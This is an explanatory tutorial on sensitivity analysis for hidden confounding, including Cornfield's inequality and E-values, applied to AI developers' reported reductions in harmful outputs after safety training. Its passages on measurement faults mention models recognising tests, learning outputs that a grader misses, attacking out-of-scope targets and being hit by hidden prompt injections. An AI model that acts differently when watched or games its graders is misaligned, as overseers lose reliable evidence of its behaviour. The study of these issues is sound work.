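# Sensitivity analysis for hidden confounding in claims that safety training lowers harmful outputs

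## What a claim about safety training says, and how a hidden cause can produce it

Sensitivity analysis for hidden confounding is a group of statistical methods for studies in which nobody assigned the treatment at random. The analyst calculates how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain an apparent effect. Epidemiologists devised the first of these methods in the 1950s, during the dispute over smoking and lung cancer. The same reasoning applies when an AI developer reports, based on usage logs or a comparison of released models, that harmful outputs became rarer after a change in safety training.

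OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is a report of this kind. On 27 October 2025 the company announced that an update to GPT-5, the default model in ChatGPT, had reduced responses that fell short of its guidelines in mental health conversations. It estimated that in real use these responses fell by 65% in conversations with signs of psychosis or mania, 65% in those about self-harm and suicide, and about 80% in those involving emotional reliance on the chatbot. The baseline is the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August 2025. The new version went live on 3 October, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a companion document with test results.

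Several details make those percentages harder to interpret. OpenAI ties the self-harm figure to the rollout of "additional safeguards and the improved model", so other safeguards were introduced along with the new model. The announcement also mentions wider access to crisis hotlines, reminders to take breaks, and the rerouting of sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. The relevant conversations are also very rare. OpenAI estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages, signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.03%, and signs of suicidal thinking in 0.05%. The company warns that at such low rates, small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably, and that its prevalence estimates may change as its methods mature and user behavior changes.

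Rarity matters because someone has to find the conversations before grading them. Suppose one message in 10,000 is a real case, and a detector wrongly flags one ordinary message in 1,000. The flagged messages would then include about ten ordinary ones for every real case. If the detector began flagging slightly more ordinary messages between August and October, few of the added messages would get a bad answer, so the measured failure rate would drop even though no response had improved. Nothing in the announcement suggests that this happened, but it gives no sample sizes or margins of error for the traffic figures.

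OpenAI also ran both versions on fixed sets of difficult prompts, where a change in the users cannot affect the result. On the mental-health set, OpenAI reports that the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 93%, so failures fell by about 90%. On a set about self-harm intent, failures fell by 47%. These results are good evidence that the model itself changed, but they do not establish how much changed in ordinary use. OpenAI built the sets around cases that its earlier models handled badly, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The reduction in failures was larger on the test set than in traffic for mental health, but smaller for self-harm.

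### The causal question

A before-and-after figure compares two periods. The causal claim concerns a single set of conversations: the harmful-output rate they had with the training change, against the rate that the same conversations would have had without it. The harmful-output rate is the share of sampled conversations or responses that a fixed grading procedure labels harmful. (OpenAI's category is broader, since a response can fall short of its guidelines without doing harm.)

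Statisticians call the change whose effect they are studying the *treatment* and the result they measure the *outcome*. Here the treatment is the change in safety training, and the outcome is whether the grader labels a response harmful. The *risk ratio* is the harmful-output rate after the change divided by the rate before it, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. OpenAI's reductions of 65% and 80% correspond to ratios of 0.35 and 0.20.

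The log doesn't contain the second of the two rates, because the old version stops answering users once the new one takes over. The analyst uses the earlier period's rate instead, which works only if the two periods were alike in everything else that affects the rate. A *confounder* is a factor that makes the periods differ in this way. It is associated with which model version answered, it affects the harmful-output rate, and it is not itself a result of the training change. If users stopped raising risky topics because the new model handled them stiffly, for example, the shift in topics would be part of the training's effect and not a confounder.

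*Randomisation* balances confounders whether or not anyone recorded them. If a coin flip decides which version answers each conversation, risky topics, distressed users and clumsy phrasings are split evenly between the versions, apart from chance. Without randomisation, the analyst can use *adjustment*, which means comparing conversations that are similar on the factors in the log. Zhang and Small (2026) note in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* that statistical methods can correct for imbalances in observed causes but not in unmeasured ones. They also note that the *Journal of the American Medical Association* bars causal language from articles on non-randomised data. Under that rule, a company with only its traffic figures could not write that an update "reduced" harmful outputs.

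### A drop with no training effect

A change in the mix of conversation topics can produce a fall as large as OpenAI's, even if the training change has no effect. An invented example compares 1,000 sampled conversations from before a release with 1,000 from after it. The model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time on risky topics and 1% of the time on harmless ones. These rates are the same before and after the release, and only the share of conversations on risky topics changes.

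| Topic | Before: harmful / sampled | After: harmful / sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 50 / 500 (10%) | 10 / 100 (10%) |
| Harmless | 5 / 500 (1%) | 9 / 900 (1%) |
| All | 55 / 1,000 (5.5%) | 19 / 1,000 (1.9%) |

The overall rate drops from 5.5% to 1.9%, a risk ratio of 0.35, and a press release could truthfully report 65% fewer harmful outputs. If the log has a column for topic, adjusting for it removes the apparent effect, because the ratio is exactly 1 within each topic. Without that column, the analyst sees only the overall rates in the bottom row.

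Confounding can make an effect appear where there is none, and it can also make a real effect appear reversed. Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives an example using data on kidney stones, in which open surgery succeeded for 78% of patients and a small puncture for 83%. Yet surgery had the higher success rate both among patients with small stones (93% against 87%) and among those with large ones (73% against 69%). Its overall rate was lower because it was used for most of the patients with large stones, who were harder to treat. About 77% of them had surgery, against 24% of those with small stones.

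The data in that example included the size of the stones, but Zhang and Small describe a case in which the decisive variable was missing. In 1976 Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling compared 100 terminal cancer patients who took large doses of vitamin C with 1,000 who did not, chosen to be similar in age, sex, type of tumour and treating clinician. The vitamin C group lived about 160 days longer on average, an enormous difference for such patients. But the comparison did not account for the stage of the disease, and a critic at the National Cancer Institute found signs that doctors had declared the vitamin C patients terminally ill much earlier in their illness. Randomised trials later found no benefit. A large effect therefore does not by itself rule out confounding by an important variable that the analyst failed to record.

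### Cornfield's argument

The idea of measuring how much confounding a claim can withstand came out of the debate over whether smoking causes lung cancer. In a large study of American men, Hammond and Horn had found about 104 lung-cancer deaths a year per 100,000 smokers and about 10 per 100,000 non-smokers, a risk ratio of 10.7 from the unrounded rates. The statistician Ronald Fisher replied that smoking and lung cancer might share a common cause, "in this case the individual genotype" (quoted in Ding and VanderWeele, *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference*, 2014). On this account, a certain gene made people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, and smoking itself did not cause the disease. Fisher could not identify the gene, and no one could settle the question by randomly assigning people to smoke.

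Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted 2009), answered the objection by assuming that the trait exists and that smoking has no effect. They then asked how much more common the trait would have to be among smokers to produce the observed figures.

The algebra is short. Let p₁ be the share of smokers with the trait and p₀ the share of non-smokers with it. Let a be the risk of lung cancer for people with the trait and b the lower risk for people without it. Because smoking has no effect by assumption, each group's risk is just an average of a and b, weighted by how common the trait is:

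smokers' risk = p₁a + (1 − p₁)b

non-smokers' risk = p₀a + (1 − p₀)b

Now divide the first line by the second. The two terms with a in them stand in the ratio p₁/p₀. The two with b stand in the ratio (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀), which is below 1, since the trait is commoner among smokers. A ratio of two sums always lies between the ratios of their parts, a fact that Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, traces to Pappus of Alexandria. So the observed risk ratio cannot be larger than p₁/p₀, or, turned round:

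p₁/p₀ ≥ observed risk ratio

Cornfield and colleagues worked with a ninefold risk, so the trait would have to be "at least nine-fold more prevalent among cigarette smokers than among non-smokers" to account for it. Because no share can exceed 100%, a trait that more than one in nine non-smokers has cannot account for a ninefold risk.

A companion inequality concerns the other link, from trait to disease. The smokers' risk cannot exceed a and the non-smokers' risk cannot fall below b, so a/b must also be at least as large as the observed ratio. Textbooks often credit both halves to the 1959 paper. Poole, in *On the Origin of Risk Relativism*, a 2010 commentary, points out that its appendix proves only the first, and that the second came later, from Bross and then Schlesselman. (The abstract does assert that a hypothetical agent must be as strongly associated with lung cancer as cigarettes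 are.)

These inequalities let researchers test what had been a vague suspicion. They looked for traits that distinguished smokers from non-smokers. Poole describes the best "neurotic" candidate in one survey, a question about how often people felt like smashing things for no good reason. Eighteen of 903 smokers answered "very often", compared with 7 of 903 non-smokers. That ratio of 2.6 is far too small to explain a risk ratio of 10. Half a century later, geneticists found the kind of gene Fisher had imagined, with variants on chromosome 15 that affect both smoking and lung cancer. But according to Zhang and Small, people with two copies have about 1.7 times the odds of lung cancer at a given level of smoking, which is also far too weak an effect to explain the link.

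A candidate confounder that falls short of the threshold is ruled out, but one that clears it may still not explain the association. Bad temper, at 2.6, clears the threshold for heart disease, where the smokers' risk ratio in the same study was only 1.7, yet smoking does cause heart disease. Jan Vandenbroucke made the general point, in a commentary that Schield reproduces on a page about Cornfield, that more confounders can be imagined when risk ratios are small, but this does not mean that any of them is at work. Besides using the inequality, the 1959 authors went through rival explanations such as age, sex, urban residence and changes in diagnosis one at a time, according to *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026). Their conclusion about the unknown agent was based partly on what was known at the time: "no such agent has been found or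 suggested".

The same argument applies to a fall in harmful outputs, with the old model in the place of the smokers. A fall of 65% means that the old rate was 2.9 times the new one. For topic mix alone to explain OpenAI's figure, some kind of conversation would have to have been at least 2.9 times as common among the graded conversations before the update as after it, and at least 2.9 times as likely to go wrong as the others. For the 80% fall, both numbers are 5. A threefold change in what distressed people write about within some ten weeks would be surprising, but a change to the detector could shift the mix of graded conversations that much overnight. A simultaneous change, such as a new safeguard that took effect for everyone on the day of the release, meets the first condition automatically. Every conversation before the release lacked the safeguard and none did afterward, so the ratio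 of the shares has no upper limit. Whether the safeguard could explain the whole fall then depends only on the second condition, which is about how much it reduces harmful outputs by itself.

### What it takes to overturn a claim

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, list three simplifications in Cornfield's version: the confounder is a single yes-or-no trait, its effect on the outcome does not depend on the treatment, and the analysis tests only whether the true effect is zero. Later methods relax these, and three families suit model logs. The E-value, which descends directly from Cornfield's inequality, is the smallest risk ratio that a confounder must have with both treatment and outcome to explain away the observed association, assuming the two ratios are equal. Bounds on omitted-variable bias serve a similar purpose for regression estimates, and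 express the confounder's strength as the share of remaining variation it explains. Rosenbaum bounds apply to matched pairs of conversations, and measure how unequal the odds of treatment within a pair could be before the evidence no longer supports an effect.

All three require a decision about what would count as overturning the claim. An analyst can ask what would bring the estimate itself to "no effect", or what would bring the nearer end of the confidence interval there. The interval is the range of values that allows for chance in the sample. Moving the end of the interval always takes a weaker confounder, sometimes a much weaker one. Zhang and Small cite a 1964 study with a lung-cancer ratio of 9.17 and an interval from 5.04 to 18.28, so a trait five times as common among smokers could bring the lower end to no effect. They also cite a study of caffeine in pregnancy, where mothers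 with a medium intake had 2.3 times the risk of an underweight baby, with an interval starting at 1.1. Hidden factors that raised the coffee drinkers' risk by a tenth would have been enough to bring that lower end to no effect, and a later randomised trial of decaffeinated coffee found no effect on birth weight.

With millions of logged conversations, the interval can be so narrow that the two standards nearly coincide. But as Ding stresses in his textbook, more data reduce the uncertainty from sampling but not the uncertainty from hidden confounding.

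The remaining standard is whether confounding could shrink the effect below a size that matters. Under Ding and VanderWeele's extension of Cornfield's conditions, both links must be at least as strong as the observed ratio divided by the true one. Suppose a safety team would regard a fall of less than 20% as too small to justify the change. To shrink a reported fall of 65% to a true one of 20%, a confounder needs links of at least 2.3, rather than the 2.9 needed to explain away the whole fall. The claim that the training lowered the rate by 65% is much easier to overturn than the claim that it lowered the rate at all, because any net confounding in the training's favour, however weak, makes the 65% figure too high.

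## State the comparison and list what else could explain it

A sensitivity analysis starts from a single number, which depends on which conversations the analyst counts and what they are compared with. Another claim from OpenAI illustrates this. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports three reductions in sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them when it should not. OpenAI had scored responses for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal. It then compared GPT-5 with the latest version of GPT-4o, the model it replaced, in early A/B tests, which normally assign users to one version or the other at random. Sycophancy was 69% rarer with GPT-5 among free users and 75% rarer among paying users, which gives risk ratios of 0.31 and 0.25. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell by 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052.

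This is better evidence than the 65% fall in the mental health figures, because an A/B test runs both versions side by side on live traffic. Readers still need to ask what OpenAI counted and what differed between the two models besides the sycophancy training.

### Decisions that come before any formula

The *unit* is what the analyst counts, such as a response, a conversation, a user or a model version. OpenAI used two units to compare factual errors in GPT-5 and GPT-4o. The share of factual claims that contained an error was 26% lower for GPT-5, while the share of responses with at least one major error was 44% lower. The second measure also ignores minor errors, so the unit is not the only difference. Counting responses gives heavy users more weight than counting users does. If the unit is the model version, a comparison of two versions has a sample of two, however many conversations each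 version answered.

The *time window* determines the baseline, and sometimes the conclusion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the 3 October version of GPT-5, but better than the 15 August version. The offline tests and early traffic measurements agreed on this, though the regression in traffic was statistically weak. Whether the release made things better or worse therefore depends on which version is the baseline. Similarly, the baseline for the sycophancy claim was a model that OpenAI had already partly corrected. Earlier in 2025, it had withdrawn an especially sycophantic update to GPT-4o and changed the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that precede every conversation.

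*Eligible traffic* is the traffic left after exclusions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They excluded temporary chats, employees, enterprise customers, API and coding-tool traffic, and conversations with attached files, and kept only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They note that their rates best represent this eligible traffic. An exclusion that works the same way in both periods doesn't bias the comparison within eligible traffic. But if many cautious users turned off data sharing around the release, the eligible population would change even if the full population did not.

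The analyst also needs to know which model answered, which can be hard to establish. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT had begun testing a system that routes individual messages in sensitive conversations to another model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a more extreme case, in a test where attackers hid malicious instructions in material that a coding agent would read. Safety filters diverted so many requests that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, supplied 95% of the valid responses credited to Fable 5.1. The attacks succeeded in 9.8% of the cases Opus 4.8 answered and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

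Comparing all eligible traffic before and after the release is safer than comparing only the messages that the new model answered. The filter chose those messages, so they may be easier than the ones the old model had to handle. In the full comparison, a separate column records which model answered each message, and any new routing counts as one of the changes that came with the release.

The *grader* should be the same for both periods. With stored conversations, the analyst can run one grading procedure over all of them at once instead of relying on labels from different months. The risk ratio is a suitable *effect measure* for rare outcomes, and the E-value can be calculated directly from it. But the ratio is the same for a fall from 40% to 14% as for one from 0.40% to 0.14%, so the analyst should also report the risk difference to show the scale.

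The last things to state are the *covariates*, the recorded facts that the analyst adjusts for. They should describe the conversation before the model first replied, such as the language, the country, the type of account, the date and the topic of the opening message. OpenAI made simple use of one such covariate, account type, by reporting separate sycophancy figures for free and paying users.

### The example log

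All the worked calculations from here on use an invented log, called the *example log*. It contains 200,000 conversations, half sampled at random from before a safety training change and half from after it. One fixed grader labelled them all. A classifier that reads only the user's first message marked each conversation as high-risk or not, and the log has no other covariate.

| Topic | Before: harmful / sampled | After: harmful / sampled | Risk ratio |
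|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 312 / 12,000 (2.60%) | 97 / 8,000 (1.21%) | 0.466 |
| Other | 88 / 88,000 (0.10%) | 43 / 92,000 (0.047%) | 0.467 |
| All | 400 / 100,000 (0.40%) | 140 / 100,000 (0.14%) | 0.350 |

The crude risk ratio is 0.35, a fall of 65%. But high-risk conversations also became less common, dropping from 12% of the sample to 8%, and that alone would have lowered the overall rate. To adjust for it, apply the old model's rates to the later mix of topics:

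8,000 × 2.60% + 92,000 × 0.10% = 208 + 92 = 300

If only the topics had changed, the later sample would have contained about 300 harmful outputs. It contained 140, so the adjusted risk ratio is 140/300, or 0.467. The crude ratio of 0.35 is the product of 0.75 and 0.467. The change in topics accounts for the first factor, the fall from 400 to 300, and something else accounts for the second, the fall from 300 to 140.

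This method, called *standardisation*, also works in the other direction. Applying the new model's rates to the earlier mix gives about 187 harmful outputs against the 400 recorded, again a ratio of 0.467. The two results agree because the ratio is almost the same in both topics. They can differ when the training helps much more in one topic than in another, so the analyst has to state which mix of topics the figure describes.

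The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted ratio runs from about 0.385 to 0.566. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is about 0.098, so the ends of the interval lie a factor of e^(1.96 × 0.098), or 1.212, below and above the estimate. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the small number of harmful outputs, 540 in total, so adding harmless conversations to the log would barely narrow the interval.

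This interval is calculated as if the conversations were independent, but in a real log they would not be. One user may try the same trick forty times in an evening, and a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals) may spread through a forum to hundreds of accounts. If such clustering doubled the variance, the interval would widen to about 0.36 to 0.61.

### Explanations that a sensitivity analysis can bound

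The remaining fall, from 300 to 140, may be due to the training or to something the log does not record. Shifts in who uses the product, in which language and for what purpose are confounders in the ordinary sense, and all three families of methods apply to them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists major product changes, new tools, world events and seasons among the factors that can change how people use a model.

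Williams and colleagues measured such shifts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, comparing how far the rates moved while a single model stayed in service with how far they changed from one model to the next. The median movement within a deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent deployments. Changes between models were larger only above the 75th percentile. A moderate fall after a release could therefore easily have happened without the release. Williams and colleagues warn that updates to system prompts and other adjustments during each deployment also confound this comparison, so users did not necessarily cause all the movement.

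A new system prompt introduced at the same time as a new model is a *simultaneous change*. It fits the definition of a confounder, but adjustment cannot remove its effect. We can adjust for topic because the old and new models each answered some high-risk conversations. But each model ran with only one of the two prompts, so information about the prompt's effect has to come from outside the log.

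Anthropic tested its models on single harmful requests, with and without a system prompt. Without one, Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses to 5.3% of requests, compared with 3.7% for the previous release, Claude Opus 5. With the system prompt used on claude.ai, the company's consumer site, the rates were 0.47% for Fable 5.1 and 1.46% for Opus 5. The newer model was therefore about one and a half times as likely as the older one to respond harmfully without the prompt, but about a third as likely with it. Someone who saw only claude.ai traffic could have credited the training with a large improvement, even though the model had got somewhat worse without the system prompt.

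Random assignment doesn't solve this either. The sycophancy A/B test can show that GPT-5 is less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but the two models differ in far more than the sycophancy reward. Crediting that reward requires a comparison in which little else changes. OpenAI made such a comparison for safe-completions, another part of GPT-5's training, which rewards a safe answer instead of a correct decision to refuse. It ran controlled internal experiments on the method in addition to comparing released models.

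### Faults of measurement

Bounds for confounding don't cover measurement problems, which change how often the grader finds harmful outputs rather than how often they occur. The clearest example is a new grading rule. When Anthropic replaced its test for influence operations, it also began to count partial help towards a harmful goal as harmful, so a model could score worse without having changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare its scores with those in earlier cards.

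The remedy is to grade the old model again. OpenAI's mental health and emotional reliance tests did not exist when it launched the August 2025 version of GPT-5, so OpenAI ran them on that version before comparing it with the October one.

A grader that stays the same can still miss a larger share of harmful outputs from one model than from the other. Suppose that in the example log it catches every harmful output from the old model but only 80% of those from the new one, equally in both topics. The true count after the change is then 175, and the adjusted ratio is 175/300, or 0.58. To explain the whole adjusted fall, the grader would have to miss more than half of the new model's harmful outputs. That is a high miss rate, but it is conceivable if developers trained the model against the same grader, because the model may have learned to write the kind of harmful answer that the grader misses.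 This is a reason to ask whether OpenAI's evaluation figures came from the same sycophancy score it used as a reward. Human graders are also an imperfect standard, since the clinicians who judged sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

If a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, its score doesn't measure how it behaves in ordinary use. This is another measurement problem rather than a confounder, because recognition is part of the model's own behaviour and may itself result from training. OpenAI reports that Astra sometimes reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, and suggests treating tests where this happens much like tests that the model saw during training. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning effort.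 Apollo tested for only a few days and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

The bias can also run in the other direction. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) observed Astra attacking out-of-scope targets in simulated cybersecurity exercises, and noted that the model often considered whether its environment was simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the test overstates the danger. Recognising a test may also have little effect on behaviour. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations showed it could largely tell tests from real use, but that this had so far changed its behaviour only modestly. The effect on a comparison between two models depends on whether recognition improves the new model's score more than the old one's. If it lowers both harmful-output rates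 by the same factor, the risk ratio does not change.

### Variables that the training itself changes

Adjusting for anything that happens after the model starts to reply, such as the length of the conversation, is a mistake. Suppose the new model responds to a distressed user by suggesting a helpline, the conversation ends sooner, and harmful outputs mostly occur late in long conversations. Some of the training's benefit then comes from shortening conversations, and comparing only conversations of equal length would discard that benefit. The comparison would also be less fair, because the conversations that still run long under the new model probably come from unusually persistent users, and the analyst would be matching them with ordinary users of the old model.

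Adjusting for length can reverse a result. HealthBench, a public test of answers to health questions, tends to give long responses higher scores. In OpenAI's published figures, GPT-5.5 outscores the later GPT-5.6 Sol by 58.4 to 55.6, but Sol leads by 57.0 to 56.5 after OpenAI adjusts for response length. The adjustment is reasonable because padding can raise a score without helping anyone. But the adjusted score measures quality at a given length, and answer length is one of the ways the models differ.

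The model's own earlier replies belong in the same category. OpenAI describes its offline tests for sensitive conversations as typically very long exchanges in which a past model has already misbehaved. These are good stress tests, but a model that behaves well from the first message might seldom end up in such an exchange in ordinary use, so a comparison that starts there can miss part of the benefit of safety training.

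### How conversations enter the sample

A detector that starts flagging more ordinary messages biases the result even if the grading is perfect. The risk is greatest when the detector uses the model's replies as well as the user's messages, because the release can then change what gets flagged. For example, each period might have 1,000 sensitive conversations, 100 of them with bad responses. If the model mentions helplines more often after the release, and the detector counts those mentions as signs of distress, it might add 200 ordinary conversations, all answered well. The measured failure rate would drop from 10% to 8.3%, although the model handled the sensitive conversations no better. A detector that uses only what the user wrote before the first reply avoids this particular error.

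Samples built from past failures bias the comparison in a different way. OpenAI tests Astra on jailbreak prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models, and says it therefore expects those earlier models to have lower refusal rates. It also uses conversations in which users of earlier models reported factual errors. Some of those errors occurred by chance. If a model fails half the time on a set of prompts and an analyst keeps only the prompts it just failed, the same model will get about half of them right on a second run. Comparing the new answers with the stored failures would then show a 50% drop in failures for a model that had not changed. Running the old model again on the same prompts removes this error, but the prompts still come from the old model's weak points, and the new model may have different ones.

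Random sampling avoids both faults, and OpenAI used a random sample of responses for its sycophancy figures. But random samples contain few examples of a rare harm. When OpenAI measured undesired responses in sensitive conversations during the GPT-5.1 A/B tests, the error bars were wide and most of the comparisons had low statistical confidence.

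## Compute an E-value for a lower harmful-output rate

After adjustment for topic, harmful outputs in the example log still fall from 300 to 140, and an analyst can apply Cornfield's inequality to this drop. The inequality sets a separate minimum for each of a confounder's two links. Ding and VanderWeele combined the links in one formula, which sets a stricter condition, and the E-value comes from that formula.

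Their method describes a confounder by two risk ratios. The *treatment ratio*, T, is how many times more common the confounder was before the change than after. The *outcome ratio*, H, is how many times higher the same model's harmful-output rate is with the confounder than without it. If the confounder has many levels, as the user's language does, T is the largest before-to-after ratio among the levels, and H compares the riskiest level with the safest. If H differs between the old and new models, the analyst uses the larger value.

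Both ratios apply to conversations with the same recorded covariates. In the example log, a hidden factor matters only if it differs between the periods within the high-risk topic or within the other topics.

### Why the bounding factor holds

The reasoning is easiest to follow for a yes-or-no trait. Suppose the trait is that the user frames the request as fiction. Let s be the share of conversations with this trait before the change, so that the share afterwards is s/T. The harmful-output rate is r without the trait and H × r with it. If the training has no effect, the rates in the two periods are:

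before: r × [1 + (H − 1) × s]

after: r × [1 + (H − 1) × s/T]

Dividing the upper line by the lower gives the ratio that the trait would produce by itself. That ratio grows with s, so it is largest when s = 1, meaning that every conversation had the trait before the change and one in T had it afterwards. Substituting s = 1 gives the *bounding factor*, the most that a confounder with these two ratios can distort a risk ratio:

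bounding factor = H / [1 + (H − 1)/T] = T × H / (T + H − 1)

Ding and VanderWeele's proof covers any confounder or set of confounders. They replace the confounders with an imaginary yes-or-no trait whose two levels have the highest and lowest risks found across the original levels, and show that this trait's treatment ratio never exceeds T. The proof also holds if the training has an effect, because the same algebra then applies to the old model's rates on the two periods' conversations.

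The bounding factor is always smaller than both T and H. It is 1.33 when both are 2, and only 5.26 when both are 10. We can check the bound using topic, which the log does record. High-risk conversations were 1.5 times as common before the change, and the old model was 26 times as likely to answer them harmfully, so the bounding factor is 1.5 × 26 / 26.5, or 1.47. The actual distortion was smaller, at 400/300, or 1.33. With these ratios, it would have reached the bound only if all of the earlier conversations were high-risk, and only 12% were.

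### From the bounding factor to the E-value

Many pairs of ratios could explain a given result, and the E-value is the pair in which T and H are equal. Call their common value x and the observed risk ratio RR. The bounding factor then has to equal RR:

x² / (2x − 1) = RR, so x² − 2RR × x + RR = 0

This quadratic equation has two solutions. One is below 1 and describes no confounder of the required kind. The other is:

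E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For the risk ratio of 10.7 between smokers and non-smokers, the E-value is about 21, twice Cornfield's threshold.

The formula works only for ratios above 1, since a ratio of 0.467 would put a negative number under the square root. The analyst therefore swaps the two periods and uses 1/0.467, or 2.14, which means harmful outputs were 2.14 times as common with the old model as with the new one. Ding and VanderWeele prove the rule for protective treatments by swapping the group labels in the same way.

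The relabelling also fixes the direction of T, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose a harmless use of the model, such as fixing spreadsheets, grows from 5% of traffic to 20%. T measures what became rarer, which here is every other use. Those uses shrank from 95% to 80% of traffic, so T is 1.19, not the 4 by which spreadsheet use grew. Even if fixing spreadsheets never led to a harmful output, its growth could lower the overall rate by only 16%.

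For the example log, the calculation is:

RR = 300/140 = 2.143

E-value = 2.143 + √(2.143 × 1.143) = 3.71

The confidence limit nearest to 1 is 0.566. Its inverse is 1.767, which gives an E-value of 2.93. Allowing for clustered conversations moved that limit to about 0.61, which lowers the E-value to about 2.7. If an interval contains 1, its E-value is 1, because the data are compatible with no effect even without a confounder.

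A confounder can also explain the result if its two ratios are unequal. For a given T, the smallest outcome ratio that suffices is RR × (T − 1) / (T − RR).

| Treatment ratio, T | Outcome ratio needed to explain the estimate | Outcome ratio needed to reach the interval limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | no value is enough | 7.6 |
| 2.5 | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 3.71 | 3.71 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
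| 9 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The two ratios are interchangeable, so 3 and 5 work in either order. Checking each ratio against a separate threshold is not enough. If a confounder has ratios of 2.5 and 6, both exceed Cornfield's minimum of 2.14 and the larger exceeds the E-value, but the bounding factor is only 2.0, which is too small to explain the whole fall.

### OpenAI's two percentages

OpenAI's 65% fall is a risk ratio of 0.35, which inverts to 2.86 and gives an E-value of about 5.16. The 80% fall inverts to 5 and gives an E-value of about 9.47. OpenAI gives no confidence interval for either figure, so outsiders cannot calculate the E-value for the interval limit, which could be much lower. If equal samples contained 40 bad responses before the update and 14 after it, also a 65% fall, the upper limit of the interval for the risk ratio would be about 0.64, with an E-value of about 2.5. With 400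 and 140 bad responses, the E-value for the limit would be about 4.1.

The large E-values also do little to rule out that simultaneous changes, such as OpenAI's other safeguards, explain the reduction, since these would need an outcome ratio of only 2.86 or 5 to do so.

Another result in the same announcement shows why E-values are a poor way to rank evidence. Clinicians judged that undesired responses to difficult mental health conversations were 39% less common with the new GPT-5 than with GPT-4o. The E-value for that ratio is about 2.7, roughly half the value for the 65% fall measured in traffic. OpenAI does not say whether the two models answered the same conversations. If they did, a change in users could not explain any of the difference, and the result with the lower E-value would be better protected against this confounding.

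### Smaller effects, common outcomes and absolute differences

An E-value can also be calculated for a target other than "no effect". If we again treat a fall of less than 20% as too small to matter, confounding only has to move the log's ratio from 0.467 to 0.80, a factor of 1.71. Using 1.71 instead of 2.14 in the E-value formula gives 2.82. The corresponding value for OpenAI's 65% figure is 4.0.

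An analyst can also assume a confounder of a given strength and multiply the estimate and its interval by the bounding factor. If T and H are both 2, the log's adjusted ratio could rise from 0.467 to at most 0.62, with an upper limit of 0.75, so a substantial fall in harmful outputs would remain. If both are 3, the ratio could reach 0.84, and the upper limit would just pass 1. These figures apply the same bounding factor in both topics. Ding and VanderWeele's result holds within each group of similar conversations. When the groups' ratios differ, the safe choice for the overall effect is the bound closest to no effect. The two topics in the example log have almost identical ratios, so the choice makes no difference here.

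An analyst who has both rates can divide them to get the risk ratio, even when the outcome is common. Logistic regression instead reports *odds ratios*, which are close to risk ratios when outcomes are rare but can differ substantially when they are common. (The odds of a harmful output are its probability divided by the probability of a harmless one.) For outcomes with a frequency of 15% or more, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of the odds ratio before calculating the E-value. Suppose failures on a difficult test set drop from 40% to 20%. The risk ratio is 2 and its E-value is 3.41. The odds ratio is 2.67, and treating it as a risk ratio would give an inflated E-value of 4.77. Taking the square root first gives an E-value of 2.65, which errs on the cautious side here.

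The bounding factor also applies to absolute differences. If T and H both equal 2, confounding could have inflated the log's predicted 300 harmful outputs by a factor of at most 1.33, so the old model's true figure for these conversations would be at least 225. The recorded figure is 140, so the training would still have prevented at least 85 harmful outputs per 100,000 conversations. If the team wanted to be sure that the training prevented more than 50, a bounding factor of 300/190, or 1.58, could reduce the number prevented to 50. This corresponds to an E-value of about 2.5. Ding and VanderWeele advise against also stating the confounder's strength as differences, because the resulting conditions become weaker as the confounder's number of levels grows.

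### The dispute over E-values

The E-value's proponents wanted it to become routine. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (VanderWeele, Mathur and Chen, 2018) proposed that studies following its template always report one. The Global Flourishing Study reports one for each association, according to its methods paper, *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study*.

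Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019), in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, objected that calculating E-values automatically may give researchers an excuse not to think seriously about confounding. The E-value's proponents VanderWeele, Mathur and Ding replied in the same journal with *Correcting Misinterpretations of the E-Value* (2019). Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) then surveyed how researchers used E-values, in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, and found 87 papers with 516 E-values. Only 14 of the papers concluded that confounding threatened their results, and only 19 compared their E-values with the strength of confounding expected in their field. Poole added in a commentary on the survey that none of the papers included any other sensitivity analysis for confounding.

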